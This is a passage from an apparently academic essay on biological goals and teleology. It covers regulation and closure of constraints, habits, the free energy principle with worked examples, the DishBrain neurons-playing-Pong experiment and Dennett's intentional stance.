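A body also has to cope with changes in its surroundings. Bich, Mossio and colleagues (2015), in *Biological regulation*, call the closed network that produces and maintains an organism's parts its constitutive regime. This network can absorb some disturbances on its own. In many chains of chemical reactions, for example, the final product binds to the enzyme at the start of the chain and slows it down, so the cell makes less of the product when it builds up. This is negative feedback, but Bich and colleagues don't count it as regulation, because the amount of product directly determines how fast the enzyme works and no separate part deals with the disturbance. In this respect it resembles Room C, whose heater weakened as the room warmed.

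They reserve "regulation" for second-order control, in which one part of the organism controls other constraints. A regulatory subsystem has to meet five conditions:

- The organism's constitutive regime produces the subsystem.
- What the subsystem does is not tied to how much of it the regime produces. Bich and colleagues call this dynamical decoupling.
- A specific change inside or outside the organism activates it.
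- It then switches the constitutive regime from one way of working to another.
- The new way of working copes with the change.

Their main example is the lac operon, a set of genes that the bacterium *E. coli* needs for digesting the sugar lactose. *E. coli* does better on glucose, so making the enzymes for lactose is wasteful when glucose is available or lactose is absent. Two proteins prevent this waste. One, a repressor, sits on the DNA and blocks the genes. When lactose is present, the cell makes a molecule from it that attaches to the repressor and changes its shape, so that the repressor comes off the DNA.

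Removing the repressor isn't enough to get the genes working properly. An activator protein also has to attach to the DNA nearby, where it helps the cell's copying machinery to start. The activator can attach only when it is carrying a small signalling molecule called cyclic AMP, which is plentiful when glucose is scarce. The cell therefore makes the enzymes in quantity in only one of four situations:

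| Glucose | Lactose | Repressor blocking the genes? | Activator attached? | Enzymes for lactose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Absent | Yes | No | No |
| Present | Present | No | No | Very few |
| Absent | Absent | Yes | Yes | No |
| Absent | Present | No | Yes | Yes |

The cell makes both proteins itself, which meets the first condition. It contains only about four copies of the repressor, and that number stays fairly steady while the repressor changes shape and binds to or leaves the DNA, so the subsystem is decoupled. The sugars activate the subsystem, which switches the cell from one food to another, and the cell can then live on the food available. A household thermostat meets several of these conditions too, but not the first, because the house doesn't make it.

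The claim that *E. coli* has a regulatory subsystem is a constitutive model, not a regulatory one, because it describes the cell's parts and how they work. Even if the bacterium always changed its diet at the predicted moment, a biologist could refute the claim by showing that the switch depends on how much repressor the cell makes. Fulda's *Naturalizing Biological Agency* also calls accounts of this family "constitutive".

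Bich, Mossio and Soto (2020), in *Glycemia Regulation*, apply the same idea to blood sugar. The usual diagram shows sugar and two hormones in a feedback loop around a set point, but not what established the set point. In a machine, a designer establishes it. They argue that a steady sugar level in an animal is only a means of staying alive, and that it is unclear whether any part of the body records the normal range.

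They also describe a case that a simple feedback loop doesn't explain. The hormone glucagon raises blood sugar, so high blood sugar should suppress it. But people with type 1 diabetes, who have lost the cells that make insulin, can have high blood sugar and high glucagon together. One reason is that insulin normally restrains the neighbouring cells that release glucagon. A modeller could add this link to the diagram, so the case is better evidence that a feedback model needs the right links than that feedback is the wrong idea.

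### Where the goals of a changing organism come from

Cuciniello separates two versions of the self-maintenance account. In the minimal model, an organism's goal is to keep the same organisation, and regulation keeps that organisation stable. For instance, if someone loses a kidney, the other grows to do the work of both. Cuciniello thinks this model succeeds in making goals part of nature, but only because it is a theory of physiology. It does not account for development, such as a caterpillar becoming a moth, because the organism's organisation has to change.

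In the regulative model, regulation can also change the organisation. Leonardo Bich and Derek Skillings use this model to explain development. They deny that a tadpole is an intermediate stage on the way to a frog, and think its goal lies in its present organisation. Development is a series of self-maintaining organisations, with regulation controlling each change to the next. This account doesn't use the future frog to explain development, but it has the problem that the tadpole dismantles its gills and tail, which are supposed to be part of what it is maintaining.

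The beginning of life is also a problem. Laura Nuño de la Rosa points out that when a fertilised egg first divides, its cells don't yet work together as one self-maintaining body. Bich and Skillings answer that development starts only once they do, rather than with the egg. This answer is consistent, but it requires embryologists to give up much of what they mean by "development".

Cuciniello's main worry is where the goals come from. If regulation determines which organisation a tadpole should have next, something must make that organisation the right one. The present tadpole can't, because regulation is about to replace its current organisation. If the regulatory system evolved to work as it does, as defenders of the model sometimes say, then the goals come from natural selection after all and regulation implements them. Cuciniello tentatively suggests that goals might belong to a longer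 history in which organisms also shape their own evolution. Kathryn Nave raises a related problem about change for the free energy principle.

### Wholes that cause their parts

A further objection, which Cuciniello takes from the philosopher Thomas Teufel, is that closure makes an organism its own cause. Suppose a body in January builds lung cells that are part of the body in June. If a body is just the sum of its parts, the June body is a different whole, and the January body has caused it in the ordinary way. If the two are the same whole, that whole has helped to cause the parts that make it up, and so has caused its own causes. The remaining option is that the whole is something more than its parts, which mechanism doesn't allow. Teufel concludes that natural purposes are a myth.

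Cuciniello replies that the relations between the constraints stay the same. The body's molecules are replaced, but the heart and lungs continue to depend on each other, and this dependence isn't something added to the parts. The reply works for an adult animal but not for a tadpole, whose relations change too. Cuciniello may also concede too much to Teufel. Even if the January body and the June body are two things connected by ordinary causes, the heart and lungs still maintain each other. Teufel's argument counts against Kant's idea that an organism causes itself, but goals may not require self-causation.

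DiFrisco and Gawne also object to saying that whole organisms control themselves. Biologists who look closely tend to find that some part is in control. For example, a small group of nerve cells largely sets a mammal's daily rhythm. Experimenters also can't test whether the whole is responsible, because they can't disturb it without disturbing its parts. Cuciniello answers that closure involves only parts that depend on one another, not a whole that acts on them. DiFrisco and Gawne themselves call this kind of mutual dependence a defensible form of holism.

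They are less willing to accept that goals explain anything. Saying that a wound heals because the body has the goal of healing doesn't help to predict which wounds will fail to heal, whereas knowing the chemical signals between cells does. They also discuss the lac operon, which they regard as a system with more than one stable state that evolved because food supplies vary. They say that if switching between such states shows agency, some heated fluids have it too. The five conditions are a good answer to this comparison, since a pan of heated oil doesn't build a separate part that detects changes and switches its flow. But the conditions don't show that calling the bacterium's survival a "goal" helps to predict when the switch will happen.

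Ball, in *A response to 'Biological agency'*, complains that DiFrisco and Gawne have "tilted at a broad target". DiFrisco and Gawne say that defenders of agency think neither mechanisms nor natural selection can explain agency, and Ball agrees that such a bold claim would need strong evidence. Mossio and Bich don't make that claim about goals. They hold that the constraints produce all the effects, and that the goal explains what those effects are for.

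### Goals in a web of habits

Not all of an animal's goals concern its metabolism. In *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, Barandiaran and Rama extend the idea of self-maintenance to behaviour. They use "habit" more broadly than psychologists do, for any practised routine that connects perception and movement. A habit maintains itself because each use strengthens the nerves and muscles that make the next use likely. One habit alone is more like a parasite than an individual, they say. But in a large web, habits support one another, and each can help or harm the web as a whole. The overall goal is then to keep the web going, and more specific goals are means to it.

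Barandiaran and Rama describe a goal as a temporary pull on behaviour, which no part of the animal has to encode. The pull is temporary because a goal disappears when the animal reaches it. They avoid defining a goal as whatever state a system tends to end up in, because then no animal could ever fail, and every animal's main goal would be to die. Their example is a party guest who wants ginger ale in a particular glass. The guest tries the fridge, the pantry and a shop before finding some in a café, then looks for the glass. The pull lasts until the guest has the ginger ale in that glass.

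They propose three requirements for this kind of behaviour:

- It begins in relation to a goal.
- While it lasts, the animal can correct for disturbances or try another method.
- It ends in a way that reflects what happened. After a success the animal moves on, and after a failure it tries again, changes its method or gives up.

The requirements exclude blind repetition, so a rat that keeps pressing a lever for a pellet it would refuse probably doesn't meet them. They do allow for mistakes. For example, infants who have repeatedly found a toy in one place often reach there again after watching someone hide it in another. Barandiaran and Rama treat this as poor coordination among the infant's goals and routines.

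This view is more demanding than the purely behavioural one, and it doesn't need a represented goal. But a habit can help maintain a person's web of habits while harming their body. Smoking, for example, fits well into some people's lives, where it goes with coffee, breaks and friends, and each cigarette makes the next more likely, but it damages their lungs. Barandiaran and Rama say that the two kinds of self-maintenance are distinct, so they can accept that a person has both the goal of maintaining their habits and the goal of maintaining their body. They can't use self-maintenance alone to say which goal matters more.

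### What follows for machines

Mossio and Bich say that artefacts get their goals only from outside. A knife is for cutting because people made it for that, and it doesn't keep itself in existence by cutting. The same is true of a thermostat. Its survival depends on what it does only because people may throw it away if it stops doing what they want.

On their account, a trained neural network has no goals of its own either, however flexibly it behaves, because its activity doesn't maintain the chips it runs on, which stay intact when it is switched off. A robot that made and replaced its own parts would be harder to classify. Mossio and Bich expect that anything with full closure would need chemistry so complicated that it would be almost biological. On Barandiaran and Rama's account, a robot might qualify more readily, if its routines strengthened with use and came to depend on one another.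 A network that has finished training wouldn't qualify, because its activity no longer alters the connections that shape its later behaviour.

Machines more easily count as having goals on the selection account, but how easily depends on whether training counts as selection. Some programmers breed networks by making many copies with random changes and keeping those that score best, which is selection in nearly the biological sense. Most training instead uses a calculation to adjust each connection in a single network to improve its score, with no rival networks to select among. Wright's formula still applies, since the network has its tendencies because of what they did for the score. Garson's version might apply to the maze program, which learned by trying out moves, if strengthening the moves that led to reward at the expense of others is a kind of selection among them.

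If training by reward counts as a form of selection, the maze program is much like the insect on the car bonnet. Finding water helped the insect's ancestors reproduce, and finding cheese brought the program reward, so these are the best candidates for the functions of their behaviour. A theorist of selected effects can say that the insect on the bonnet and the program in its empty corner have both failed in their function, but has to look beyond their history to find out which cues guide them.

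## The free energy principle and goals read off from what a system tends to do

We can look for a system's goals by seeing which states it is usually in, without asking about its ancestry or its parts. A fish is nearly always in water, and a healthy person's blood is nearly always close to 37 degrees. The neuroscientist Karl Friston built his free energy principle on facts of this kind. According to the principle, we can describe any system that persists as a distinct thing as if it were predicting its own sensations and acting to make the predictions come true. The states it keeps returning to then look like its goals, and the description doesn't mention an intention.

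### Surprise and free energy

Friston states the principle in terms of surprise, which here is a number rather than a feeling. If o is an observation and p(o) is its probability, its surprise is −ln p(o), where ln is the natural logarithm. Something certain has a surprise of zero, and the number grows as the observation becomes less likely. Suppose a small animal is warm 90 per cent of the time and cold the rest of the time. Then

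surprise of warmth = −ln 0.9 = 0.105

surprise of cold = −ln 0.1 = 2.303

Its average surprise over time is 0.325. An animal that was cold half the time would average 0.693, so staying within a narrow range of states keeps the average low.

Living things have to stay within such a range or they die. Colombo and Wright (2018), in *First principles in the life sciences*, repeat an illustration from Friston and a colleague. An ordinary snowflake drifts with the wind and melts when it meets warm air. A snowflake with wings could fly back up to colder air and stay frozen. It would rarely meet warm air, so warm air would be surprising, and flying would keep its surprise low.

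An animal can't easily calculate how surprising an observation is. It would have to add up all the ways in which the world might have produced the observation, and there may be far too many. Friston therefore uses a quantity that is easier to calculate and never smaller than the surprise. It is called variational free energy, and it measures probabilities, not fuel or heat. Constant, Clark and Friston (2021), in *Representation Wars*, derive this formula for it:

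F = KL[q(s) || p(s|o)] − ln p(o)

Here s is a hidden state of the world, such as a damp nest, that might have caused the observation. p(s|o) is the probability of that cause given the observation, and q(s) is the system's current estimate of this probability. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far q(s) is from p(s|o). It is zero if they match and positive otherwise. The last term is the surprise, so free energy is the surprise plus a penalty for an inaccurate estimate.

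Suppose the animal's nest is dry 80 per cent of the time. The animal is warm 95 per cent of the time when the nest is dry and 70 per cent of the time when it is damp, so it is warm 90 per cent of the time overall. One night the animal feels cold. The correct probabilities are now 0.4 for a dry nest and 0.6 for a damp one. If the animal's guess is still 0.8 for dry, the divergence is 0.335 and F is about 2.64.

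The animal removes the divergence by changing its guess to 0.4, and F falls to 2.303. This is perception, and it can't lower F any further because the animal is still cold. The animal can change the observation by moving somewhere warm, and F falls to 0.105 once it has updated its guess. Friston calls perceiving and acting in this way active inference. A generative model is his term for the whole set of probabilities, for the causes and for what each cause would make the animal feel.

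### How usual states become preferred ones

So far, the figure of 0.9 has described how often the animal is warm. The theory next treats it as something the animal expects, and then as something it wants. Pezzulo and Sims (2021) explain in *Modelling ourselves* that the theory treats the states an organism "prefers" to visit as the states it expects in advance to visit.

The animal plans by ranking courses of action by their expected free energy, which Constant and colleagues divide into two parts. The first measures how far the likely outcomes are from the preferred ones, using −ln p(o), and the second measures how much the animal would learn. Suppose one burrow is warm nine times in ten and another half the time. On the first part alone, the warmer burrow scores 0.325 and the other 1.204. A lower score is better, so the animal should go to the warmer burrow unless it could learn a good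 deal from the other.

If a stone lies in the shade 90 per cent of the time, shade has a surprise of 0.105 and sun a surprise of 2.303, the same figures as for the animal's warmth and cold. Yet hardly anyone would say that the stone prefers shade. A stone moved into the sun will stay there, whereas the animal would leave a cold nest. The frequencies don't measure this difference in how they respond to a disturbance. Adding a requirement to return after a disturbance excludes the stone but includes the marble in the bowl again.

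In animals too, the usual state can differ from the preferred one. A stray dog may be hungry most days. Colombo and Wright quote other critics, who ask whether the first amphibian to leave the water should have dived straight back in, and whether a wolf that suddenly finds plenty of deer should eat only its usual amount.

Defenders of the principle have two replies. One is that an animal may accept some surprise now to learn something that prevents more surprise later. This could explain the amphibian's excursion but doesn't help much with the wolf, which would learn little from a second deer. The other reply is that p(o) describes the states characteristic of a *kind* of animal, not the life of one individual. Dogs that were always starving left few puppies, so being fed is characteristic of dogs even if this dog is usually hungry. That is a reasonable answer, but it derives the dog's goal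 from natural selection rather than from how often states occur in the dog's own life.

### The physics of "as if"

Friston acknowledges that much of his theory consists of "as if" statements. *The Physics of 'As If'* opens with a joke about a physicist whose solution to a dairy farmer's problem works only for spherical cows in a vacuum. The philosopher Michael Kirchhoff had argued that scientists can find generative models and inference in the brain only by idealising it. Friston replies that an "as if" description needn't be an approximation. An astronomer predicting the moon's path can treat it as a sphere with a position and a velocity. That description is exact at that scale, although it omits the craters that someone landing there would need to know about.

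The argument for applying this to brains depends on a boundary called a Markov blanket, a set of states through which the inside and outside of a system affect each other. A cell's receptors, for example, carry influences inward, and the parts that move it carry influences outward. If we know the states of the boundary, learning about the outside adds nothing to what we know about the inside. Friston argues that what happens inside such a boundary is mathematically equivalent to inference about what lies outside, and that this equivalence "licences a teleological or functionalist interpretation" of the brain at a suitable scale.

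Being justified in talking this way isn't evidence that the brain has goals. Friston himself says the equivalence allows several interpretations. We can describe a brain's activity as inference, but if the mathematics is the same, we can also describe the inference as a quantity moving downhill, like the temperature of the room with the constant heater. The moon example doesn't help us choose between these descriptions, because treating the moon as a sphere predicts its orbit well whether or not it is one.

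### A principle for guiding theories

Hohwy instead defends the principle as an analysis of what it means for a self-organising system to exist. In his view, the reasons for believing it are therefore mathematical and conceptual, and it's a mistake to look for experimental support. Its role is to regulate "process theories", which describe how particular systems work. One is predictive coding, in which higher levels of the brain predict the activity of lower levels and receive a signal when the prediction is wrong.

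Hohwy thinks theories of learning need this guidance because many of them assume a teacher. Suppose a child learns to tell dogs from sheep because an adult says "dog" or "sheep" each time. The theory still has to explain how the child knows what the adult's words apply to. A learner that reduces the gap between its predictions and its sensations has a standard of error without any teacher. Hohwy argues that every process theory that conforms to the free energy principle will have such a standard, which gives theorists a reason to prefer theories that conform.

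Understood this way, the principle resembles Kant's rule for studying trees, and no measurement of a brain could refute it. Hohwy also compares it to the principle of stationary action, and adds that a projectile conforms to that principle without computing anything. His defence therefore supports only the modest claim that a theorist can use the free energy principle to decide which theories of the brain are worth testing. The theorist still has to test those theories to find out whether the brain represents a goal.

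### Grading goals by how far a model reaches

In 2024, the philosopher Majid Davoody Beni and Friston proposed grading goal-directedness by the "temporal depth" of a system's generative model, meaning how far the model reaches into the past and future. They were trying to distinguish people from stones and weather.

A cup of tea cools toward the temperature of the room. Beni and Friston allow that this is end-directed in a basic sense, but the rate of cooling depends only on the present difference in temperature, and the tea has no expectations about what it will do. Suppose a woman adds cold milk because she expects the tea to scald her. She might take a small sip first to find out. Her model includes her possible actions, even those she never takes, and what would follow from each. She can therefore minimise expected free energy, whereas the tea at most minimises free energy in the moment.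 They hold that people, unlike the weather, can have goals in the full sense. They group natural selection with the tea because selection adapts organisms to their surroundings without anticipating anything.

The distinction is useful, but the woman is different because some of her brain states represent outcomes that haven't happened. Dependence on the present can't be the difference, since her expectations are also present states of her brain.

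That is very close to the representational view of goals. It also makes the proposal constitutive, because something in the woman has to carry the model. Beni and Friston warn against taking every feature of such models as a literal picture of the system, and sometimes write that sophisticated systems look "as if" they compare their options. If the depth belongs only to the scientist's description, an inventive enough scientist could give the tea a deep model too. To rule that out, Beni and Friston need evidence that the system uses its predictions, such as the experiments with disliked pellets were designed to provide.

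### A truth about everything and a theory of brains

The philosopher Daniel Williams has accused defenders of the principle of equivocating. They sometimes present it as a redescription of the existence of anything that persists, and sometimes as an account of how living things manage to persist. The redescription may well be true of everything it covers, but it has no important consequences for how brains work. An account of how brains or bodies keep going would have such consequences, but it might be false, because a system could persist in some other way. Williams objects that defenders treat their theory of brains as if it were as certain as the redescription.

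Colombo and Wright find a similar problem when they reconstruct the argument. It starts from the physical fact that living things stay away from equilibrium with their surroundings, whereas a dead body comes to match them. It then equates staying alive with keeping certain variables, such as temperature, within limits, and equates that with having a low average surprise. The last step is that minimising free energy is a way of keeping surprise low. Some of these links are stipulations. If "adaptive" simply means "avoiding surprise", then adaptive systems avoid surprise by definition, and a biologist who uses the word in its ordinary sense has learned nothing about animals. Colombo and Wright also point out that the principle's scope varies between versions, with some covering only brains, others all living things, and others social networks and artefacts as well.

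Defenders can answer that principles in physics work in the same way. Nobody can derive a planet's orbit from the principle of stationary action without adding facts about masses and forces. Similarly, the free energy principle combined with assumptions about the brain gives a theory that an experiment could refute. This answers the charge that the principle is useless, but defenders who make this argument accept Williams's main point, because the resulting theory is only as certain as the added assumptions.

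*A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle*, an online defence of the principle, makes this concession explicitly. The AI researcher Steven Byrnes had complained about describing a lizard that moves between warm and cool spots as "predicting" a constant body temperature. The reply maintains that goals are just beliefs about the future, but grants that the principle by itself covers only beliefs about the present and so isn't a theory of agency. Active inference adds beliefs about the future as an extra assumption, which the principle may inspire but doesn't prove.

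Mechanists, who think biologists should explain things by their parts and operations, have a further objection. Colombo and Wright answer, on the mechanists' behalf, anyone who proposes that brains minimise free energy by predictive coding. Other procedures could do the same job, they say, and a mechanism made of layers of nerve cells can't explain bacteria or plants. Even if the evidence for predictive coding were overwhelming, a mechanist could say that predictive coding, not the principle, explained the brain. Colombo and Wright still recommend pursuing the principle alongside approaches that start from mechanisms or from whole organisms, though the three are partly incompatible.

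### Whose model it is

Colombo and Wright warn against attributing the contents of a scientific model to the thing it describes. They quote the example of bird flight, which engineers explain using aerodynamics even though birds know nothing about it. In *Living models or life modelled*, van Es argues that discussions of the free energy principle make this mistake. On this view, the models are tools that scientists use, and if we say that organisms also have them, we find models in so many places that the word is no longer useful. Van Es says that even if an organism's internal states change in step with its surroundings, as the equations require, this is covariation and not representation.

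In his essay on "as if", Friston writes that all models, including scientific ones, are parts of somebody's generative model, so no special class of models belongs only to science. On this view, a scientist's model of a stone is in the scientist's brain, but that gives no reason to think the stone has a model too.

Pezzulo and Sims think that the two sides often disagree because they mean different things by "representation". They distinguish four aspects that people emphasise:

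- There is a variable inside the system, separate from what it represents outside.
- The internal state resembles the structure of what it stands for.
- The state has content, so it can be correct or incorrect.
- The system can use the state before the external event happens, or without it.

A thermostat's metal strip is separate from the room's air and bends further as the room warms, so someone who cares most about separation or resemblance may count it as a representation. But the strip can't respond to tomorrow's frost or to a fire that isn't lit, whereas a rat can avoid pressing for a pellet that never arrives. Someone who requires that a representation be usable in the absence of the event will therefore attribute one only to the rat. Pezzulo and Sims don't settle which requirement is correct, and they add that an organism might be a model of its surroundings without having one.

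Constant and colleagues hope to reconcile the two sides of this dispute. They count a process as representational if it is about something and has conditions for being satisfied. They argue that reducing the divergence in the formula for F meets this standard, because q(s) can match the probabilities of the hidden causes better or worse. They add that the brain can also have pathways that work without representations. The argument is good if q(s) belongs to the brain. To show that it does in the example of the damp nest, a physiologist would have to find some activity in the animal that changed as the guess went from 0.8 to 0.4, and show that the animal's movements depended on it. Without that evidence, q(s) might be a number that appears only in our description, like the 20 in the equation for the room with the constant heater.

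### Stability is not self-production

The philosopher Kathryn Nave objects that the principle leaves out what is special about living things. In *Every body's gotta eat* (2022), she compares organisms to the control centre of Britain's electricity grid, which uses millions of sensors to hold the voltage steady at 400 kilovolts. If demand rises when people make their morning coffee, the centre can order a power station in Wales to release water from a mountain reservoir. It also forecasts demand and the weather so it can act in advance.

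The control centre even depends on its own success, because it runs on electricity from the grid. If it failed to keep the grid running, its backup generators would eventually run out of fuel. But its transistors and copper wires would still be there, and it could carry on as before when the power came back. A cell has to keep rebuilding its own parts, so it falls apart for good when deprived of energy.

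Nave concludes that holding something steady is different from having a goal. A pendulum returns to its lowest point and the grid returns to 400 kilovolts, and the free energy principle describes both in the same way it describes an organism. Nave says the principle's defenders must therefore either treat goals as a convenient way of talking or attribute them to nearly everything, which would be "mathematically-motivated animism". Nave looks for real goals instead in organisms whose parts maintain one another, an arrangement that Mossio and Bich describe as closure of constraints.

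Many defenders would be happy to treat talk of goals as a convenience. Others could appeal to temporal depth, which excludes the pendulum. But the control centre forecasts tomorrow's demand and prepares for it, so by that standard it has a better claim to goals than a bacterium that follows a chemical gradient without planning. Nave would rank them the other way round, because the bacterium makes itself and the control centre doesn't. The two standards measure different things, and we can't use evidence about prediction to settle which one we should use for goals.

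Nave's argument also has a gap. A cell's fragility explains why its activity matters to its survival, which is a good reason to call it alive, but it is less clear why only something fragile could have a goal. A torpedo follows a ship around obstacles, and it wouldn't obviously be any more directed at the ship if its casing decayed unless the engine ran. Nave can reply that the torpedo's success makes no difference to the torpedo. That is true, but someone who thinks goals are about directing behaviour will say that a thing can have a goal without benefiting from reaching it.

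Nave also objects to how the principle handles change. To calculate surprise, we need a list of possible states and their probabilities, but Nave argues that organisms depend on changes that nobody could have listed beforehand, including changes in what they are able to do. Colombo and Wright describe a related objection from biologists who study whole organisms, which is that no living thing runs through its possible states again and again, as a long-term average requires. A defender of the principle can include both the tadpole's states and the frog's in one set of characteristic states, so that metamorphosis is no longer a surprise. This works for a change that happens in every generation, but less well for something new in evolution, because a biologist could add the new states only after they had appeared.

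In *A Drive to Survive* (2025), summarised by New Books Network, Nave extends the criticism to the whole tradition that explains purpose by feedback and stability. An interview for The Transmitter, *Is our intelligence rooted in how living organisms are organized*, also presents closure of constraints as the more promising foundation. In *What Drives the Brain* (2025), Chollat-Namy and Montévil offer another alternative, in which some disorganisation helps living things by letting them reorganise in ways nobody could have specified in advance.

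### Neurons that play Pong

An experiment with neurons in a dish gave defenders of the free energy principle a chance to use it to make a prediction. *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience when embodied in a simulated game-world* (Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues, 2022) describes a system called DishBrain. The team, which included Friston, grew brain cells from mouse embryos or human stem cells on a chip covered with electrodes, and connected the chip to a simple version of the video game Pong, in which a player moves a paddle to hit a ball.

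Eight electrodes stimulated the cells to signal where the ball was. The computer recorded activity in two other areas of the chip, and moved the paddle up if one was active and down if the other was. If the paddle hit the ball, all the electrodes delivered the same stimulation at 100 hertz for a tenth of a second. If it missed, the cells received four seconds of unpredictable stimulation, and the ball restarted in a random direction. Kagan and colleagues reasoned that if neurons act to avoid surprise, they should change their activity to miss less often.

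A miss could be very common at first and still be surprising in the relevant sense, because each burst of noise was different. This differs from the case of the warm animal, where cold was surprising only because it was rare. The cells were supposed to prefer predictable input, not whatever usually happened to them.

In the main experiment, Kagan and colleagues compared the first five minutes of each 20-minute session with the rest. They ran 399 sessions, 101 with mouse cells, 138 with human cells and the others as controls. In some controls the chip held only the liquid that feeds the cells, in others living cells moved the paddle without receiving any information about the ball, and in others a computer moved it using random numbers. The average number of hits in a row increased only for cells that received the game's signals. Kidney cells, which aren't electrically active in the way neurons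 are, didn't improve. More paddle movement alone doesn't explain the improvement, since the paddle moved most in the random-number sessions, where results were no better than in the other controls.

The improvement was statistically clear, with a t value (the average gain divided by its uncertainty) of 6.15 for the mouse cells and 10.44 for the human cells. The human cells' average gain was about 0.9 of the standard deviation in gains between sessions, which is fairly consistent, though all those sessions came from only 11 cultures. The cells still weren't good at Pong. Late in the session, the human cells had more rallies of over three hits than the random-number control, but not significantly more than the chips without cells. The mouse cells had more long rallies than those chips, but didn't miss the first ball significantly less often. The human cells had also started out worse than most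 of the controls.

In a second experiment, Kagan and colleagues changed what happened after a miss. Some cultures got the unpredictable noise as before. For others, the stimulation stopped for a while, and then the ball restarted in a random direction. The rest got no feedback, and the ball bounced and play continued. All the cultures received information about the ball, but only those that got the noise improved significantly during the sessions, so the information alone wasn't enough. The cultures that got silence did better than those that got no feedback, but by a smaller margin than those that got noise.

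This fits the prediction, but the evidence for the theory behind it is weaker. Kagan and colleagues measured how disordered the cells' own activity was, as a rough stand-in for surprise. The disorder rose after the noise, as they expected, but it rose even more after silence, although the cells learned less from silence. They call the results supportive but "not conclusive". They also mention a more ordinary explanation, in which the regular pulses strengthen the connections that were active before a hit, while the noise disrupts those that were active before a miss. This mechanism would resemble the old theory of habits, and it could be true whether or not the free energy principle has any wider use.

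The word "sentience" in the title caused most of the argument. Thirty scientists replied in *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish* (Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues, 2023), which described a widespread negative reaction among researchers. The Science Media Centre had collected a friendlier comment when the study came out, but one that still described the results as simple circuit responses. In *Scientific communication and the semantics of sentience*, Kagan, Razi and colleagues (2023) answered that they had meant their terms technically. "Surprise" referred to −ln p(o), a "belief" was a probability distribution, and "sentience" meant responding to sensory impressions through adaptive internal processes. They admitted leaving out some earlier work that their critics named, and suggested that future papers include glossaries.

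The definitions answer the charge that the team claimed to have found feelings in a dish. *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* lists their use of "sentience" as one that doesn't imply conscious experience, and avoids the word because it causes this confusion. But the technical definitions also limit what the experiment can show. If a "belief" is only a probability distribution, finding that cells have beliefs doesn't help to show that they have a goal in mind.

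Later work has mostly pursued other questions. *Dynamic Network Plasticity and Sample Efficiency in Biological Neural Cultures* (2025) compares how much training DishBrain cultures and artificial learning programs need to improve. Yalın (2026), on a personal website, discusses whether about 800,000 neurons might be enough for conscious experience. Neither bears much on whether the cultures have goals, because a system can learn quickly without representing what it is learning to achieve, and a goal needn't be conscious.

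The DishBrain data support calling the cultures goal-directed in a modest behavioural sense. The cultures' activity came to produce more hits, and this depended on feedback about hits and misses. Evidence that the cells could cope with a wide range of obstacles would strengthen the case. Reversing the feedback, so that a hit brought noise and a miss brought the regular pulse, would also help. If the cells then learned to miss, it would suggest that they had been directed at predictable input and that hitting the ball was only a way to get it.

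The data don't support the claim that the cells represent a goal. The experiment had no equivalent of the test with the disliked pellets, and the cultures seemed to learn the game again in each new session. On the biological views, playing Pong isn't a goal of the cells, because their ancestors were never selected for it and playing well didn't feed or repair the cells. Kagan and colleagues speak of "externally defined goal-directed behavior". They decided which electrodes stood for the ball, which cells moved the paddle and what counted as a miss.

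## Goals as an observer's description, and the charge that everything has one

The goal that Kagan and colleagues attributed to their neurons came partly from the researchers. On the observer's view, every goal is like this. A goal is part of a description that somebody uses to predict what a system will do. The system has the goal if the description predicts its behaviour well enough, whether or not the system represents the goal, evolved to reach it or stays alive by pursuing it. The main difficulty is that a determined observer can find such a description for anything, even a chair.

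### Predicting by goals

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, compares three ways to predict what something will do. From the physical stance, we use the laws of physics and what the thing is made of. From the design stance, we assume that it will work as designed, so we can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it has a spring or a battery. From the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe and want, given its situation, and then predict that it will do whatever would satisfy those wants if those beliefs were true.

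In a story of Dennett's, someone overhears a woman on the phone asking her husband, who is coming home within the hour with his boss, to buy wine on the way. The listener can predict that a car will soon stop outside and that two people will get out, one of them with a bottle. The listener's success would look like magic to anyone who knew nothing of beliefs and desires. A visiting Martian makes the same prediction using only physics, and has to plot the path of another car over hundreds of metres to find out that the two cars won't collide.

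Dennett holds that having beliefs and desires is nothing more than being reliably predictable, over a wide range of behaviour, by an observer who attributes them. A system has a particular goal if the interpretation that best predicts its behaviour includes that goal. This account improves on the behavioural view in cases such as a cat waiting at an empty mouse hole. There is no mouse for the cat to be directed at, but an observer can predict what it will do by attributing to it the goal of catching a mouse and the false belief that one is inside.

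Dennett considers the objection that this approach would give everything beliefs and goals, even a lectern. We could say that the lectern believes it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. A rational lectern with that belief and desire would stay put, as the lectern does. Dennett answers that this attribution doesn't help us predict anything we couldn't already predict. We already knew the lectern would stay where it was, and invented the belief and desire to fit. By contrast, the person listening to the phone call identified the husband's goal first and used it to make the prediction.

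That answer seems to make goals depend on how much the observer knows. The philosopher Robert Nozick asked about Martians so good at physics that they could predict the stock market particle by particle. They wouldn't need the intentional stance, so perhaps we have goals only from the point of view of less clever observers. Dennett replies that a broker can order 500 shares of General Motors with many different finger movements and words, and the market will respond the same way to all of them. A Martian who predicted only the movements that actually occurred would miss this. Dennett concludes that we are free to adopt the intentional stance or not, but how well it would work is a "perfectly objective" matter.

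### When a pattern is real

A decade later, Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, gave a test for whether a pattern is really there. A picture might have 900 dots in ten rows, with each row alternating between ten black dots and ten white, starting with black. Listing the colour of every dot takes 900 bits. Stating the rule and listing the dots that break it takes far fewer, provided there are few such dots. Ten bits are enough to pick out one position among 900, so nine stray dots add about 90 bits. With enough stray dots, the rule saves nothing. On this test, a pattern is real if some description that uses it is shorter than the full list, whether or not anyone has thought of that description.

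Predicting a system from its goal can take far less computation than predicting it from its rules. In the Game of Life, each cell in a grid switches on or off according to how many of its neighbours are on, and in principle somebody could build a chess-playing computer out of these cells. An observer could find the computer's next move by applying the rule to trillions of cells over hundreds of thousands of steps. If the observer realised that it was playing chess, they could look for the best move instead, and would usually be nearly right.

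The test also excludes the lectern without relying on what anyone knows. "It stays put" completely describes the lectern's behaviour, and adding a belief about civilisation only lengthens the description. The thermostat is closer to the borderline. Bennett (1993), who counts himself in Dennett's camp, makes a point about the thermostat's switch in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* that applies here. If one mechanism covers every case, mentioning the goal shortens the description very little.

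A set of data can contain more than one real pattern. Dennett imagines two people betting on the next dot in a series. Jones uses a simple rule with many exceptions, and Brown uses a complicated rule with few. Both make money, so neither is under an illusion, and there may be no fact about which of them has found the correct pattern. If goals are patterns of this kind, two observers can attribute different goals to one animal and both be right.

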